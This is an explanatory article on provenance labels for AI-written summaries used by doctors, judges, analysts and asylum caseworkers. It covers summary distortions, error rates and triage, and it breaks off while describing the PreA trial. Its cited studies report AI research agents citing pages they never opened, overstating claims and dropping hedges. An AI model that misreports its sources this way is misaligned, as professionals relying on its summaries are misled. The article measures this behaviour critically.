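# Provenance labels on AI summaries used in professional decisions

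## What a provenance label tells the reader of an AI summary

An AI summary is a short text that a language model writes from longer source records, such as clinical notes, court filings, interviews or intelligence reports, for someone who will act on it. Doctors, lawyers, judges and intelligence analysts increasingly work from such summaries without reading the records in full. The provenance of a statement in a summary is who first asserted it and what people or software did to it before it reached the reader. *PROV-Overview* (2013), a W3C web standards document, notes that people use information about how a thing was made to judge its quality and trustworthiness. A provenance label is any notice, link, grade or record that gives the reader some of this information, and how much the reader can learn from it depends heavily on its kind.

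### From a childhood rash to a prescription

A nurse fills in an intake form and writes "patient reports a rash after penicillin as a child". A language model later summarizes the patient's chart and writes "penicillin allergy". A doctor treating the patient for an infection reads the summary but never opens the form, and so prescribes a second-line antibiotic, which doctors normally reserve for when the usual one is unsuitable.

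This patient is invented, but many real patients are like them. About one in ten hospital patients has a penicillin allergy on record. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (Elkhalifa, Devey and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than one in ten of those records reflects a real, clinically significant allergy. Most of the entries go back to a childhood event that nobody investigated.

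Some of the information was already missing before any software processed the form. The form doesn't show how soon after the dose the rash appeared, what it looked like, or whether the patient has since taken penicillin without trouble. According to *Real-Life Application of the Penicillin Allergy Decision Rule (PEN-FAST) Score*, viruses cause many childhood rashes, and people often mistake these for penicillin allergies. Still, a doctor could learn from the form that the evidence is the patient's own memory and that the reaction was a rash that happened long ago.

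The summary leaves out all of that and gives a diagnosis that nobody made. The doctor has no way to notice, because a good summary might also contain "penicillin allergy" for a patient who stopped breathing after an injection last year and whose allergist confirmed the cause. Even with careful reading, the doctor can't tell from those two words which kind of record they came from.

The original line would have given the doctor a reason to ask questions. In *High-Risk Penicillin Reaction Flags in the Medical Record*, Novotny, Elmansy and colleagues (2025) studied 230 patients with a reported penicillin allergy at one US allergy clinic. For 196 of them, the reaction had happened at least five years earlier. Allergists who took a proper history judged 200 of the patients low-risk and only two high-risk. Of the 119 who then had allergy testing, one tested positive. Doctors without allergy training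 can do some of this sorting with PEN-FAST, a short scoring rule. Elkhalifa and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the patients it classifies as low-risk react to a supervised dose.

Avoiding penicillin was still a sensible choice for someone who had only the summary. Elkhalifa and colleagues point out that giving penicillin to a truly allergic patient is a rare mistake that ward staff notice immediately, while withholding it from someone who could have taken it is a common one whose harm nobody sees.

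The harm shows up in large groups. Joerger, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Penicillin Allergy Labels on Children Treated for Outpatient Respiratory Infections*, studied about 201,000 children and found that those with a recorded penicillin allergy were nearly five times as likely to receive a second-line antibiotic. In a British cohort, Blumenthal, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Risk of meticillin resistant Staphylococcus aureus and Clostridium difficile*, found that patients with a recorded allergy had a 69% higher risk of MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, and attributed more than half of the excess to the substitute drugs. Keum, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Penicillin allergy labels increase risks of MRSA colonization*, compared 125,792 US children who had a recorded allergy with as many matched children who did not, and found MRSA in 1.6% of the first group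 and 0.6% of the second. Deaths were also higher in the first group, 0.6% against 0.3%, but they are harder to attribute to the allergy record because the matching covered only a few conditions, and children with a recorded allergy may have been sicker in ways it missed.

### Why a summary arrives without its sources

*Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* explains that a language model writes by computing which token, a word or piece of a word, most probably comes next. To summarize a chart, the model adds one token at a time, predicting each from the chart, the instruction and the summary so far. "Penicillin allergy" is a stock phrase in medical writing and the nurse's clumsier sentence is not, so the model is probably more likely to produce the stock phrase. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, saw something similar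 with hedges, where "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia". Without special instructions, the three 2025 models they tested turned roughly two in five of the findings the models kept into flat assertions. The researchers suspect that the models learned this from training text in which writers had already removed the hedges.

Older summarizing software was mostly extractive. It copied important sentences from the source, so every line of the summary could be traced back to it. Language models write abstractive summaries, made of new sentences, so developers have to add the links to the source. They can have the model cite passages as it writes, or they can search the record afterwards for the passage that fits best. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's attention, the internal weights that govern how much each part of the input affects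 the next word. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) presents a compromise, which is to extract sentences first and let the model only paraphrase them. This made the sources easier to find.

In retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches relevant documents and gives them to the model before it writes. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers on the subject, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) stress that the standard version of this technique does not produce references unless developers build them in.

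### Attribution and the four kinds of label

The simplest form of provenance is attribution, wording within a sentence that shows who asserted something, such as the nurse's "patient reports". If the summary had kept "patient reports" and "as a child", the doctor would have known, without clicking on anything, that the allergy record was based on an old memory. The other kinds of provenance appear outside the sentence and give the reader different information.

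An AI-authorship label shows whether AI wrote any of the text. The current working build of HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide from the organization behind a widely used format for exchanging health records, requires software that follows it to put a standard code on every record that AI has influenced in any way. The code is the same whether the AI wrote the whole record or altered one field, though a second, optional code can mark the field. It doesn't show whether a clinician checked the result. The doctor would learn from the code on the penicillin summary that AI was involved, but would find the same code on a summary that had copied the nurse's line word for word. The code may be a reason for general caution, but it gives the doctor no reason to doubt the allergy more than anything else on the page.

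A source link, which can be a citation, a highlight or a click, shows the reader which passage lies behind a statement. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) reports a test with 46 clinicians of an interface in which clicking a summary sentence opens the original note and highlights the sentence that matches best. One click on "penicillin allergy" would have shown the doctor the nurse's line, and the doctor could have followed it up. But the doctor has to click. Clinicians in the test liked being able to check only the statements that were important or unexpected. A penicillin allergy is important, but one patient in ten has it on record, so a doctor may see no reason to check it. The link also leads only to the form, which doesn't show what actually happened to the child's skin.

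Suppose instead that the summary had carried the note "self-reported, never tested" beside the allergy. This is a source rating, a judgment of how reliable a source is or how credible a piece of information is, and it helps the reader decide how much to rely on the statement. It would have been close to ideal for this doctor, who could have seen why the allergy entry was doubtful without clicking anything. But someone has to make that judgment well. Allergy records already contain something similar, a risk flag, though it rates the reaction rather than the source. When Novotny and colleagues compared these flags with allergists' assessments, the allergists agreed with the high-risk flag for only one of the 107 patients who had one. The only patient who tested positive had no high-risk flag.

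The process record shows how the text was produced and who took responsibility for it. It stores the inputs, the model, the first draft, the edits and the name of the person who signed the text. HL7 makes this record optional and warns that a missing record is not evidence that AI was uninvolved. A full record can include the AI system and its version, the instructions, the patient data used and any human reviewer. The doctor at the bedside would learn little from this, because the record would list the intake form among the inputs, and perhaps a colleague's signature, but the allergy would look as certain as before.

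An investigator would learn much more, because comparing the form with the first draft shows exactly where "reports a rash" dropped out. The process record can also show what the model never saw. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an early chart summarizer at UC San Diego Health that ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and took in only discharge summaries and physicians' notes from the emergency department and outpatient clinics. A tool like that would miss a pharmacist's note that the patient later took amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, without any reaction, so its summary could be wrong about the patient even if it was faithful to everything the model read.

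### Accuracy, confidence and explanation

A correct provenance label identifies the passage a statement came from, but it doesn't show that the statement is true. For example, a summary may say "penicillin allergy" and link those words to the patient's intake form. If the model worked from that passage, the link is correct even if the patient is not allergic. A statement can also be true without provenance. If the patient is allergic but the summary gives no source, the reader can't tell what the statement is based on.

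A badly named label can mislead readers about what was checked. Parambath and colleagues' interface labeled a summary sentence "verified" if its closest match in the original note scored at least 0.70 for similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. "Penicillin allergy" and "patient reports a rash after penicillin" concern the same drug and the same complaint, so such a pair might well pass. "Verified" therefore means only that the note contains a similar sentence. Parambath and colleagues set the threshold by having clinicians review matches and did not validate it statistically.

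Confidence is a separate matter. Du and colleagues distinguish uncertainty in the source text from the model's internal confidence as it writes, and the penicillin case shows why the distinction is useful. A model may assign a very high probability to "penicillin allergy" as the next phrase just because the phrase is common in charts, even though the evidence in this chart is poor. The doctor needs to know about the evidence, so a figure such as "95% confident" next to the allergy would make things worse if it measured only the model's confidence in the phrase.

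Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help much either. It might reply that a rash after penicillin suggests an immune reaction. That is a reasonable clinical argument for the conclusion, but the model produces it by the same word-by-word prediction as the summary, and the doctor still doesn't know who first reported the rash or whether anyone tested for an allergy. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative.

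### What doctors, judges and analysts receive

According to *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, a patient's record can run to hundreds or thousands of notes. A doctor can't read them all before a consultation, so they typically get a summary. Parambath and colleagues point out that a doctor who has just seen the patient can check a summary of the visit against memory, but a summary of many years of care often goes to a doctor who has never met the patient and can't tell a rare but true detail from a mistake by the model.

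*Judging AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the federal judge who tried a challenge to a Texas election law. The trial had about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. Merlin, a document-review tool, summarized testimony with links to the transcript, and the judge used those summaries as a starting point for finding evidence. After the court had published its own findings, the judge tested the tool by having it draft findings too. Its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), first wrote 1,685 summaries of the documents and then wrote an answer from those summaries, so the draft was two steps removed from the record. The answer was 12 pages long, of which two or three were relevant.

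In the judge's case, the parties disagreed about which legal standard applied, and the draft used the plaintiffs' choice, strict scrutiny. The judge also chose strict scrutiny, but suspected that the tool had done so because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. If so, one side's argument had been presented as the standard, much as a patient's report was presented as a diagnosis in the penicillin case. A judge who read only the draft could not have known that the number of briefs had produced the answer.

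Intelligence analysts get digests of many reports, and they need provenance more than most because, as B and colleagues put it, they can't report anything without knowing its source. Their own readers can't check what they write. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence in *AI and Expertise* as a kind of delegation, because policymakers can't sit in on a foreign government's deliberations and must rely on others to see and interpret for them. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced AI "coworkers" that will help analysts draft key judgments and compare their drafts with the agency's standards (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). By then the agency had produced its first intelligence report without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans*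 (2026). A claim that one source made to one case officer may now pass through a report, a digest and a machine-drafted judgment before a policymaker reads it, and the words "a source claims" can drop out at any of those points.

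## How summaries change what the source said

The penicillin summary left out that the allergy was only reported by the patient. Summaries can distort a record in other ways, some easier to notice than others. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Kind of distortion | Source record | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: a statement with no basis in the record | Nothing about smoking | "Former smoker" |
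| Factual error: a wrong version of something in the record | Apixaban, a blood thinner, 2.5 mg twice a day | "Apixaban 5 mg twice a day" |
| Omission: something the reader needed is missing | The patient stopped taking the blood thinner in May | No mention of it |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | "MS", a cardiologist's shorthand for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve | "Multiple sclerosis" |
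| Changed emphasis or sentiment: true details that give a different impression | Pain is better, but the patient still can't climb stairs | "Recovering well" |
| Overweighting of text that comes early | Day 1: probably pneumonia. Day 4: heart failure | Two sentences on pneumonia, a passing mention of heart failure |
| Conclusion broader than the source supports | In one trial, 40 nurses made fewer mistakes after a nap | "Naps reduce medical errors" |
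| Lost attribution or hedging | "Wife thinks he may have had a small stroke" | "History of stroke" |

These kinds overlap. "Recovering well" changes the tone by leaving something out. "History of stroke" loses a hedge, and if the patient never had a stroke, it is also a factual error. Researchers define these kinds differently, so two studies can count the same mistake under different names.

### What a reader can notice

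Someone who has only the summary can catch a distortion when it clashes with something else they know. Multiple sclerosis looks odd in a list of heart problems, and a pharmacist would question a 50 mg dose of apixaban. But readers are unlikely to notice an incorrect dose of 5 mg, which is a normal amount, or an incorrect "former smoker", which fits many patients. A sweeping claim about naps may make a careful reader suspicious, but the summary doesn't show how the claim should be limited. A changed tone, too much weight on early notes or a lost hedge usually leaves a sentence that reads normally.

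Mistakes about when something happened are also hard to notice, because every other detail may be correct. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (2026), Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write one-sentence summaries of patients' histories. In early attempts it presented long-standing conditions as new complaints and attached old test results to the current visit. Adding three physician-written examples to the prompt made these errors much less common but did not eliminate them. A doctor who mistakes an old normal result for a current one could fail to order a test the patient needs.

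Omission is the hardest distortion to notice because it leaves no sentence for a reader to check or for a source link to attach to. If a summary omits that a patient stopped taking a blood thinner, the doctor would have to read the record to find out, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Omission is also hard to define, since every summary leaves out most of its source. Whether a missing detail counts as an error depends on the decision the reader is making. A surgeon planning an operation needs to know about the blood thinner, while a dermatologist looking at a mole may not.

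### Error rates in hospital summaries

Early results were poor. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries*, a 2023 preprint, Williams and colleagues found that only 33% of GPT-4's summaries were free of errors. Hallucinations, or fabricated statements, appeared in 42%, and 47% left out clinically relevant information. Since only 67% contained any error, at least a fifth of all the summaries must have had both problems.

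Newer models seem to fabricate less, but they still leave things out. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports no hallucinations or distortions by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in 75 answers about research papers. Two smaller models made a few such errors. All four omitted information, Gemini 2.5 Pro the most. They tended to omit the same information, so asking a second model to check the first may not help much with omissions.

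A pilot at Stanford had a similar result in hospital work. For ten weeks, a tool running on Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a nightly summary of each patient's stay for 11 physicians. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the tool produced 1,274 summaries covering 384 discharges, and the physicians used its text in 57% of cases. They gave safety feedback on 100 summaries and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They saw no potential for harm in 88% of unedited summaries. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators judged that it posed no risk. Grolleau published the results in May 2026 as *Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes of AI-Generated Hospital Course Summaries*, according to the medical reference service epocrates (2026).

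As that title indicates, these are the errors that physicians noticed and reported. Attending physicians know their patients, so they can spot gaps that a later doctor would miss. One common type of omission in the pilot was diagnostic uncertainty, including competing diagnoses that the physicians had not ruled out. TechTarget quotes the study's conclusion that such gaps were identifiable on review and did not alter immediate decisions. After discharge, however, a later doctor may read the diagnosis left in the summary as settled.

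Bodanki, Capone and colleagues got a less favorable result at Mount Sinai, a seven-hospital health system in New York, when they evaluated a summarizer built into the patient record. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that the tool wrote 706 summaries and used, on average, 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes often repeat each other, so the tool didn't necessarily miss 94% of the useful information. But if only one note recorded that a patient had stopped taking a blood thinner, there was a good chance the tool didn't use that note.

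The Mount Sinai researchers also built an AI detector that split the summaries into small factual statements and checked them for hallucinations. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements. Yesil Science describes the flagged statements as fabricated, but a flag doesn't prove that. In a validation test, the detector and physicians agreed on about 97% of statements, but the test covered only five summaries. The 3% disagreement also means the true hallucination rate could be a few points higher or lower than 12%.

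The tool was also inconsistent. When it regenerated a summary, the new version had the same meaning as the old one in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. A doctor normally sees one version and can't know what another run would have included.

### Why one error rate misleads

Stanford's 2% is a share of summaries, while Mount Sinai's 12% is a share of statements, so the figures don't show that Mount Sinai's tool hallucinates six times as often. Mount Sinai's summaries contained about 60 statements each, so the detector flagged about seven per summary on average. The same rate could mean that every summary contained a suspected hallucination, or that most contained none and the flags were concentrated in a few.

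A rate per statement also depends on how finely the researchers divide the text. If they split one correct sentence into four small facts, it counts as four correct statements instead of one, which lowers the error rate without changing the summary. The rate also excludes omissions, because it covers only statements that appear in the summary. A tool that wrote only two facts about each patient, both correct, would have an error rate of zero.

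A count of errors also doesn't measure how serious they are. For the patient in the table, "former smoker" and the missing blood thinner would each count as one error, but only the missing blood thinner could lead to a stroke. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) reports a blinded comparison of 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco, analyzed in July 2024. The AI summaries contained an average of 2.91 errors each, and the physicians' summaries 1.82. Reviewers scored the potential harm of every error from 0 to 7, where 4 or more meant possible permanent harm. Six of the roughly 290 AI errors and five of the roughly 180 physician errors scored that high. The AI summaries therefore had about 60% more errors but almost the same number of dangerous ones, although these numbers are too small to establish that the two are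 equally safe.

### Changed tone and early text

Changes of tone are harder to count, because someone first has to decide what the original tone was. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had several models summarize product reviews and broadcast interviews. They used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to classify each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. Averaged across the models, the summary's classification differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases.

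To measure overweighting of early text, Alessa and colleagues split each original into three equal parts and calculated how similar in meaning each part was to the summary. They counted a summary as biased if its similarity score was more than 0.05 higher for the beginning than for the middle, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This happened in 10.12% of cases. They call the threshold a simple heuristic, and the measure leaves out the end of the text.

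Neither figure is quite an error rate. In one example from Alessa and colleagues, a customer likes a tablet's price and apps, complains about its storage and battery, and finally returns it. The classifier rated the review neutral and GPT-3.5's summary negative, so the study counted this as a change of framing. The summary left out that the customer enjoyed the tablet most of the time. But someone who returns a tablet has a fairly negative opinion of it, and the summary may have captured that opinion better than the "neutral" label did. Peer reviewers objected that summarizing always involves choosing what to emphasize, and that the study had no human-written summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues agreed that the study can't show whether models summarize better or worse than people.

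The models were also small or old, but the newer ones did no better. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from 2025, changed the classification of 41.9% of the interviews, compared with 24.8% for GPT-3.5.

In the study's experiment on decisions, seventy people read either original product reviews or AI summaries and said whether they would buy the product. Readers of the summaries chose to buy in 84% of cases and readers of the originals in 52%. The summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more. As UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* explains, the researchers had picked examples with extreme changes of framing. In all of them, the summary had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. In the paper's first version, which covered four models, only about 4% of product reviews changed in that direction, and the most common change was from positive to neutral.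 The experiment is good evidence that a change of tone can alter a buying decision, at least for headsets and radios, but it doesn't show how often that happens with ordinary summaries.

People also drop conditions when they summarize their own findings. The paper's abstract leaves out this selection and says people are "32% more likely" to buy after reading an AI summary. The gap is 32 percentage points, which makes a purchase about 60% more likely.

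### Conclusions broader than the source

Research papers usually state a result for particular patients, doses and periods. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested whether ten models kept those limits in 4,900 summaries of abstracts and articles. One abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The summary left out the dose and the 26-week period, and it added a claim about safety, which the abstract's conclusion had not mentioned.

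Peters and Chin-Yee looked for changes from a limited group to a whole category, from the past tense to the present, and from a finding to a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When the models summarized the same abstracts, the number rose to 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for Llama 3.3. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies often increased the number further. ChatGPT-4o's rose to 80 and DeepSeek's from 46 to 87, although Claude's fell to 24.

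Some of these changes are slight. Changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" counts as broadening the claim, though many readers would treat the two as the same. Still, in a separate test on 100 full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in AI summaries as in the summaries that expert writers had published for physicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*. Those writers are a demanding standard, and a university press office might have done worse.

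Later work suggests that the tendency has continued, though it measured preferences rather than summaries. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5 preferred unqualified general statements for reporting science, while human respondents clearly disliked them.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They tested AI systems that search for documents and write reports with citations. For each main claim in a report, one AI agent looked for supporting evidence in the cited documents and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. An AI judge then scored the claim from 1 (faithful) to 5, where 3 or more meant that the claim was materially stronger than its evidence. On the largest set of questions, 27% of claims by GPT 5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 52% by Claude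 Opus 5.5 and 93% by Gemini Deep Research. The true rates may be lower, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more.

Source links are especially poor at exposing one pattern in these reports, in which a system combines several well-sourced findings into a conclusion that none of the sources tested. For example, one report claimed that three techniques for speeding up a model would work together, although the evidence only covered them separately. A reader who clicked on every citation would find real support for each part of the claim. Similarly, an intelligence analyst could easily check a digest against all twenty reports it summarizes, find support in each one, and still come away with a conclusion that nobody had reached.

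These systems often cited pages they hadn't opened. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of the pages it cited, and GPT 5.6 Luna opened 19% and otherwise relied on short search excerpts. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave Sonnet 5 the full documents, its share of overstated claims fell from 61% to 51%. Without the documents, instructions to match each claim to the strength of the evidence reduced the share to 44%. With both, it fell to 25%. The effect of the instructions seems to differ from what Peters and Chin-Yee found with prompts, perhaps because "match the evidence" is a more specific request than "avoid inaccuracies", or because the models have improved at following such requests.

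### Physicians' summaries and the AI label

Physicians also omit things and make mistakes. In Golchini and colleagues' study, 21 emergency physicians compared GPT-4o's one-sentence summaries with those written by physicians for the same 99 visits, without knowing which was which. They preferred the AI summary for 50 visits and the physician's for 38, with 11 ties. The AI summaries scored higher for accuracy (4.18 versus 3.40 on a five-point scale), completeness and usefulness.

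The study design favored the AI. Raters checked both summaries against the notes the model had received, but the original physicians had also examined and talked to the patient, so a true detail from the bedside could look like an invention. Golchini and colleagues say their results are probably upper limits on the AI's advantage. The preference itself is also uncertain. Excluding ties, raters preferred the AI's summary in 57% of comparisons, and the margin of error includes an even split.

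Other comparisons are less favorable to the AI. In the UCSF discharge study, reviewers gave the two kinds of summary similar marks for overall quality but found the AI's less comprehensive. They also rated the AI's summaries as more harmful overall, though both averages were below 1 out of 7. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 pairs of summaries at NYU Langone after junior doctors had spent three minutes editing each pair. The edited AI summaries were more complete than the physicians' but still contained more fabrications. The tool, the physicians and the task probably determine which kind of summary leaves out more.

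If only AI text carries a label, an unlabeled summary may look safer than it is. One patient in Golchini and colleagues' study had a suspected clot in a brain vein, but the final MRI did not appear to show one. Both the AI's summary and the physician's stated the clot as fact. An AI-authorship label would have made the reader suspicious of the AI's summary but left the same mistake unmarked in the physician's. A note beside the diagnosis, such as "suspected at first, not seen on final MRI", would have worked equally well in both.

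Showing who wrote a summary is still useful because it helps readers judge a detail that appears nowhere in the notes. A physician may have learned the detail while seeing the patient, and the reader can call the physician to ask. If the summary came from a model that saw only the notes, the detail has no legitimate source.

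## Self-reports summarized and sorted by AI

A self-report is a person's own account of symptoms, events or a complaint. The penicillin entry began as one. The origin of a summarized self-report is part of its meaning, because the same symptom can enter a record in several ways.

If an intake summary lists "has chest pain", the reader can't tell who established this. "Says she has chest pain" shows that the patient reported it and suggests she raised it herself. "Answered yes when the chatbot asked about chest pain" shows that she might not have mentioned it without the question, and she may have meant a twinge last month. A prompted answer isn't always weaker evidence, since some people don't mention a serious symptom until someone asks. But a doctor who knew about the prompt would first want to find out what she meant by yes.

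How people are asked can change their answers a great deal. In *How experiences become data* (2013), researchers asked participants in malaria and HIV drug trials a general question about their health, then went through checklists with them. Fifteen of 16 South African participants and 65 of 76 Tanzanian ones reported different things the second time. In South Africa, the general question produced 23 reports of adverse events, and the checklists added 20 more. In Tanzania, the checklists added only one adverse event to the original six, but 245 items of medical history to the original 285.

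### How a chatbot's questions shape the account

Small differences in how a question is worded can change how much patients report. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) reviews an experiment with 20 family physicians and 224 patients. When physicians asked whether there was "something else" the patient wanted to discuss, fewer concerns went unaddressed than in earlier visits, and the visits took no longer. In a separate analysis of 302 consultations, patients described more symptoms after a general opening question than after a request to confirm a problem the doctor had already named. A chatbot that opens with "You booked about your knee, is that right?" may therefore get a shorter list of symptoms than one that asks what is wrong.

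Intake chatbots also choose their follow-up questions. AMIE, a system from Google, keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and asks questions that would help it decide between them. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. If a heart problem is high on such a system's list early on, it will probably ask about chest pain and breathlessness. If acid reflux is high on the list, it may ask about meals. The resulting history may then fit the suspected diagnosis partly because the system chose its questions based on that diagnosis.

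Doctors steer their patients in the same way, but they remember which questions they asked. Someone who reads only a chatbot's summary doesn't know what the chatbot asked. The physicians in the AMIE study also received the full transcript, which includes the questions.

AMIE then told patients about possible diagnoses before they saw the physician. In interviews, physicians said patients arrived with a clear, organized story, and visits had moved from gathering information to verifying it. This probably helps in most visits. But if the chatbot helped the patient build the story, hearing the patient repeat it confirms less than it seems to.

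A chatbot can also bring out concerns that the clinic's own intake missed. Two people who started a chat with AMIE wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their chart. One concern involved pregnancy and the other mental health, and the study excluded both patients because it did not cover those subjects. Other concerns may never come up. Health professionals in *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage*, a Swedish interview study, said that some patients skip questions that seem irrelevant and that stomach pain is easier to describe than mental distress.

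### How a summary changes the account

Sorin and Klang distinguish failures in what the chatbot asks from failures in how it summarizes the answers, because they need different corrections. If the chatbot never asked about other concerns, even a perfect summary will omit them. But if the patient said "I think this is anxiety" and the summary reads "symptoms caused by anxiety", the reader could catch the change by clicking a link to the patient's words. A summary can also record that a patient denies a symptom nobody asked about, or attribute a relative's observation to the patient.

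Clinicians' accounts differ from patients' too. Sorin and Klang cite a study of 6,722 emergency patients in which patients and physicians disagreed about the main complaint in 32.6% of cases. Patients typically named two symptoms, while physicians named one. Some of those physicians may have been right to put a more dangerous problem first, but the patient still had the other concern.

The British government uses AI summaries of asylum interviews to help decide claims. The interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), decision-makers in a 2024 pilot took 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts with the summaries. The designers left out references to the transcript to keep the tool simple, and some users said this reduced the time they saved.

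The Home Office concluded that the tool had no effect on the quality of decisions. Its reviewers checked a sample of decisions from the groups with and without the tool, and a similar share from each passed. None of the people interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced them, although such influence is hard to notice in oneself. The result also applies only to screened summaries, because specialists had removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete before any decision-maker could use them.

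That screening did not continue at the same scale after the tool went to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants the Home Office to suspend the tool, found that experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries (22%) failed. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so stricter marking may explain some of the rise from 9%.

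Often, only the person who gave an account can tell that a summary has left out their "I think". In *Asylum*, Norris (2026), the responsible minister, told Parliament that decision-makers must still read all the evidence in a case. If they do, they can catch a bad summary. Illingworth points out that claimants may correct the interview record but never see the summary, so they can't catch its errors. Norris also confirmed that the Home Office gives claimants no details of the tools it uses. AMIE, by contrast, summarizes its understanding for the patient during the chat and invites corrections.

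### Triage and the reports nobody opens

Triage determines which reports a professional sees, and in what order. A professional who reads a summary might notice a mistake in it, but may never open a report that the software has ranked too low.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses a language model to summarize and sort tips that the public sends to its immigration enforcement agency, ICE. According to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the department's AI inventory, the model writes a short English summary of each tip and recommends a case category. Analysts see the summary before the details, and the categories help them get to urgent tips sooner. The department classes the tool as "not high-impact". Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) explains that the high-impact class is for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions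 that significantly affect rights or safety. Analysts make the decision on each tip they open, but if the model puts a tip in the wrong category and it waits for weeks as a result, the model's output may be the main reason for the delay.

Such mistakes are hard to find. In a hypothetical case, a clinic receives 1,000 self-reports, of which 20 are urgent, and its triage tool flags 100 for a nurse to read that day.

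| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 84 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 896 | 900 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The tool has caught 80% of the urgent reports. The nurse sees 84 false alarms but none of the four misses, so any complaints from staff will be about false alarms. If the clinic responds by making the tool flag fewer reports, the tool will probably miss more of the urgent ones.

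Information about how reports were selected has to go on the list as a whole, for example "100 of 1,000 reports shown; staff checked 90 of the rest and found none urgent". Even if all 100 flagged reports carried an accurate AI-authorship label and working source links, the nurse would still know nothing about the other 900.

Even that note would be less reassuring than it sounds. The tool missed four urgent reports, and each unflagged report has a one in ten chance of being among the 90 checked. The check therefore finds 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 urgent reports on average, and about 66% of the time (0.9⁴) it finds none. If the tool had missed 12 of the 28 urgent reports, the check would still find none 28% of the time. When the tool has missed four and the check finds one, multiplying by ten gives an estimate of ten misses, more than twice the true number.

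To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four, staff would have to read about 475 of the 900 reports, which would defeat much of the purpose of the tool. Checking a small sample of each batch and combining the results over time takes less work per batch. Ten batches like this one would give 900 checked reports and an average of four misses found, with less than a 2% chance of finding none. Staff can also check more of the reports that the tool nearly flagged, as long as they keep some random checks for urgent reports that it ranked near the bottom. They can also look for misses by checking whether patients who later went to an emergency department had sent a report that nobody opened.

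### The PreA trial

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial in China that tested a chatbot's reports without this problem, because every patient still saw a specialist. The chatbot, PreA, interviews patients on their phones and writes a referral report with their history, possible diagnoses, and suggested tests and treatments. It ran on a small OpenAI model of the GPT-4 generation. The trial randomized 2,138 people at two hospitals and analyzed 2,069. Of these, 691 used PreA alone, 689 used it with help from staff and 689 did not use it. The 111 specialists came from 24 fields. About one in five participants was a care partner rather than the patient, so some accounts were not strictly self-reports.

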